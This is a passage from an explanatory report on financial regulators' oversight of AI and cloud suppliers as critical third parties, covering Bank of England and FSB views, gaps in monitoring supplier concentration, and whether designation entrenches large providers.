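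A committee of MPs urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In the Bank of England's April reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that an AI supplier could be designated if its failure threatened financial stability. Breeden added that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could grow quickly.

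UK financial firms now depend on outside AI for much of their important work. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The 53% covers all outside suppliers combined, so it doesn't show how many firms would suffer if one of them failed. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that advances in AI are deepening connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers.

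Both regimes cover only finance. They do not directly protect a benefits office or an adult website, and American dispensaries that scan licences are outside them altogether. A safeguard that a verifier introduces for its bank customers may also help its other customers, but supervisors cannot require the verifier to extend it to them.

### What regulators know about AI suppliers

Regulators can't supervise a shared dependency they haven't found. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined this problem in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

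Most authorities collected some data on AI use, but their definitions of AI varied widely and most of their reporting schemes were voluntary. Many asked whether firms used outside models, but few asked how critical those models were, and few examined concentration further along the supply chain. An authority could therefore know that 60 banks use AI for customer service without knowing that 50 of them depend on the same model.

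The FSB also points out that large technology companies increasingly provide both AI models and the computers to run them, so a bank that switches models may still depend on the same cloud provider. The FSB suggests measuring how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily firms could replace a supplier. Its recommendations aren't binding. In October 2025, it found that generative AI still appeared to have limited use in critical functions, but adoption has advanced since then.

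Breeden says the FSB's priority for 2026 is sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Such guidance may improve each firm's controls, but 50 firms could follow it and still all choose the same supplier.

### Whether supervision entrenches large providers

Critics of such regimes worry that regulation will strengthen the companies it is meant to control. Bank managers may treat designation as a seal of approval and feel safer buying from a supplier that regulators already inspect. The AI companies' interest in joining DORA is consistent with this, although they may simply want one European supervisor instead of repeated questions from every bank. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports a related argument from researchers that relying on big companies' infrastructure and expertise could give those companies more influence over how the EU's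 AI rules work.

Supporters can reply that designation places extra duties on the largest suppliers, not on their smaller rivals. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* distinguishes designation from authorisation. A supplier does not need designation to do business, and designation does not mean that regulators endorse its products. The Treasury can also remove a designation if the market changes.

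The reply is convincing about the direct costs but less so about the indirect ones. Banks may begin to demand the same tests and documents from every supplier, because their own supervisors will ask for them. If producing that evidence costs €2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a supplier with €10 billion in revenue and 4% for one with €50 million. Standard tests whose results many banks accept would reduce small suppliers' disadvantage. Comparing suppliers' market shares before and after designation would help to settle the argument, but the British designations are only months old.

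The requirement to plan for leaving a supplier could reduce entrenchment if the plans are realistic. The banks in the Fedwire attack had no workable alternative. Even a good plan may fail if 50 banks turn to the same substitute in the same week. According to UK Finance, an industry body, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, with an emphasis on disruption to many firms at once.
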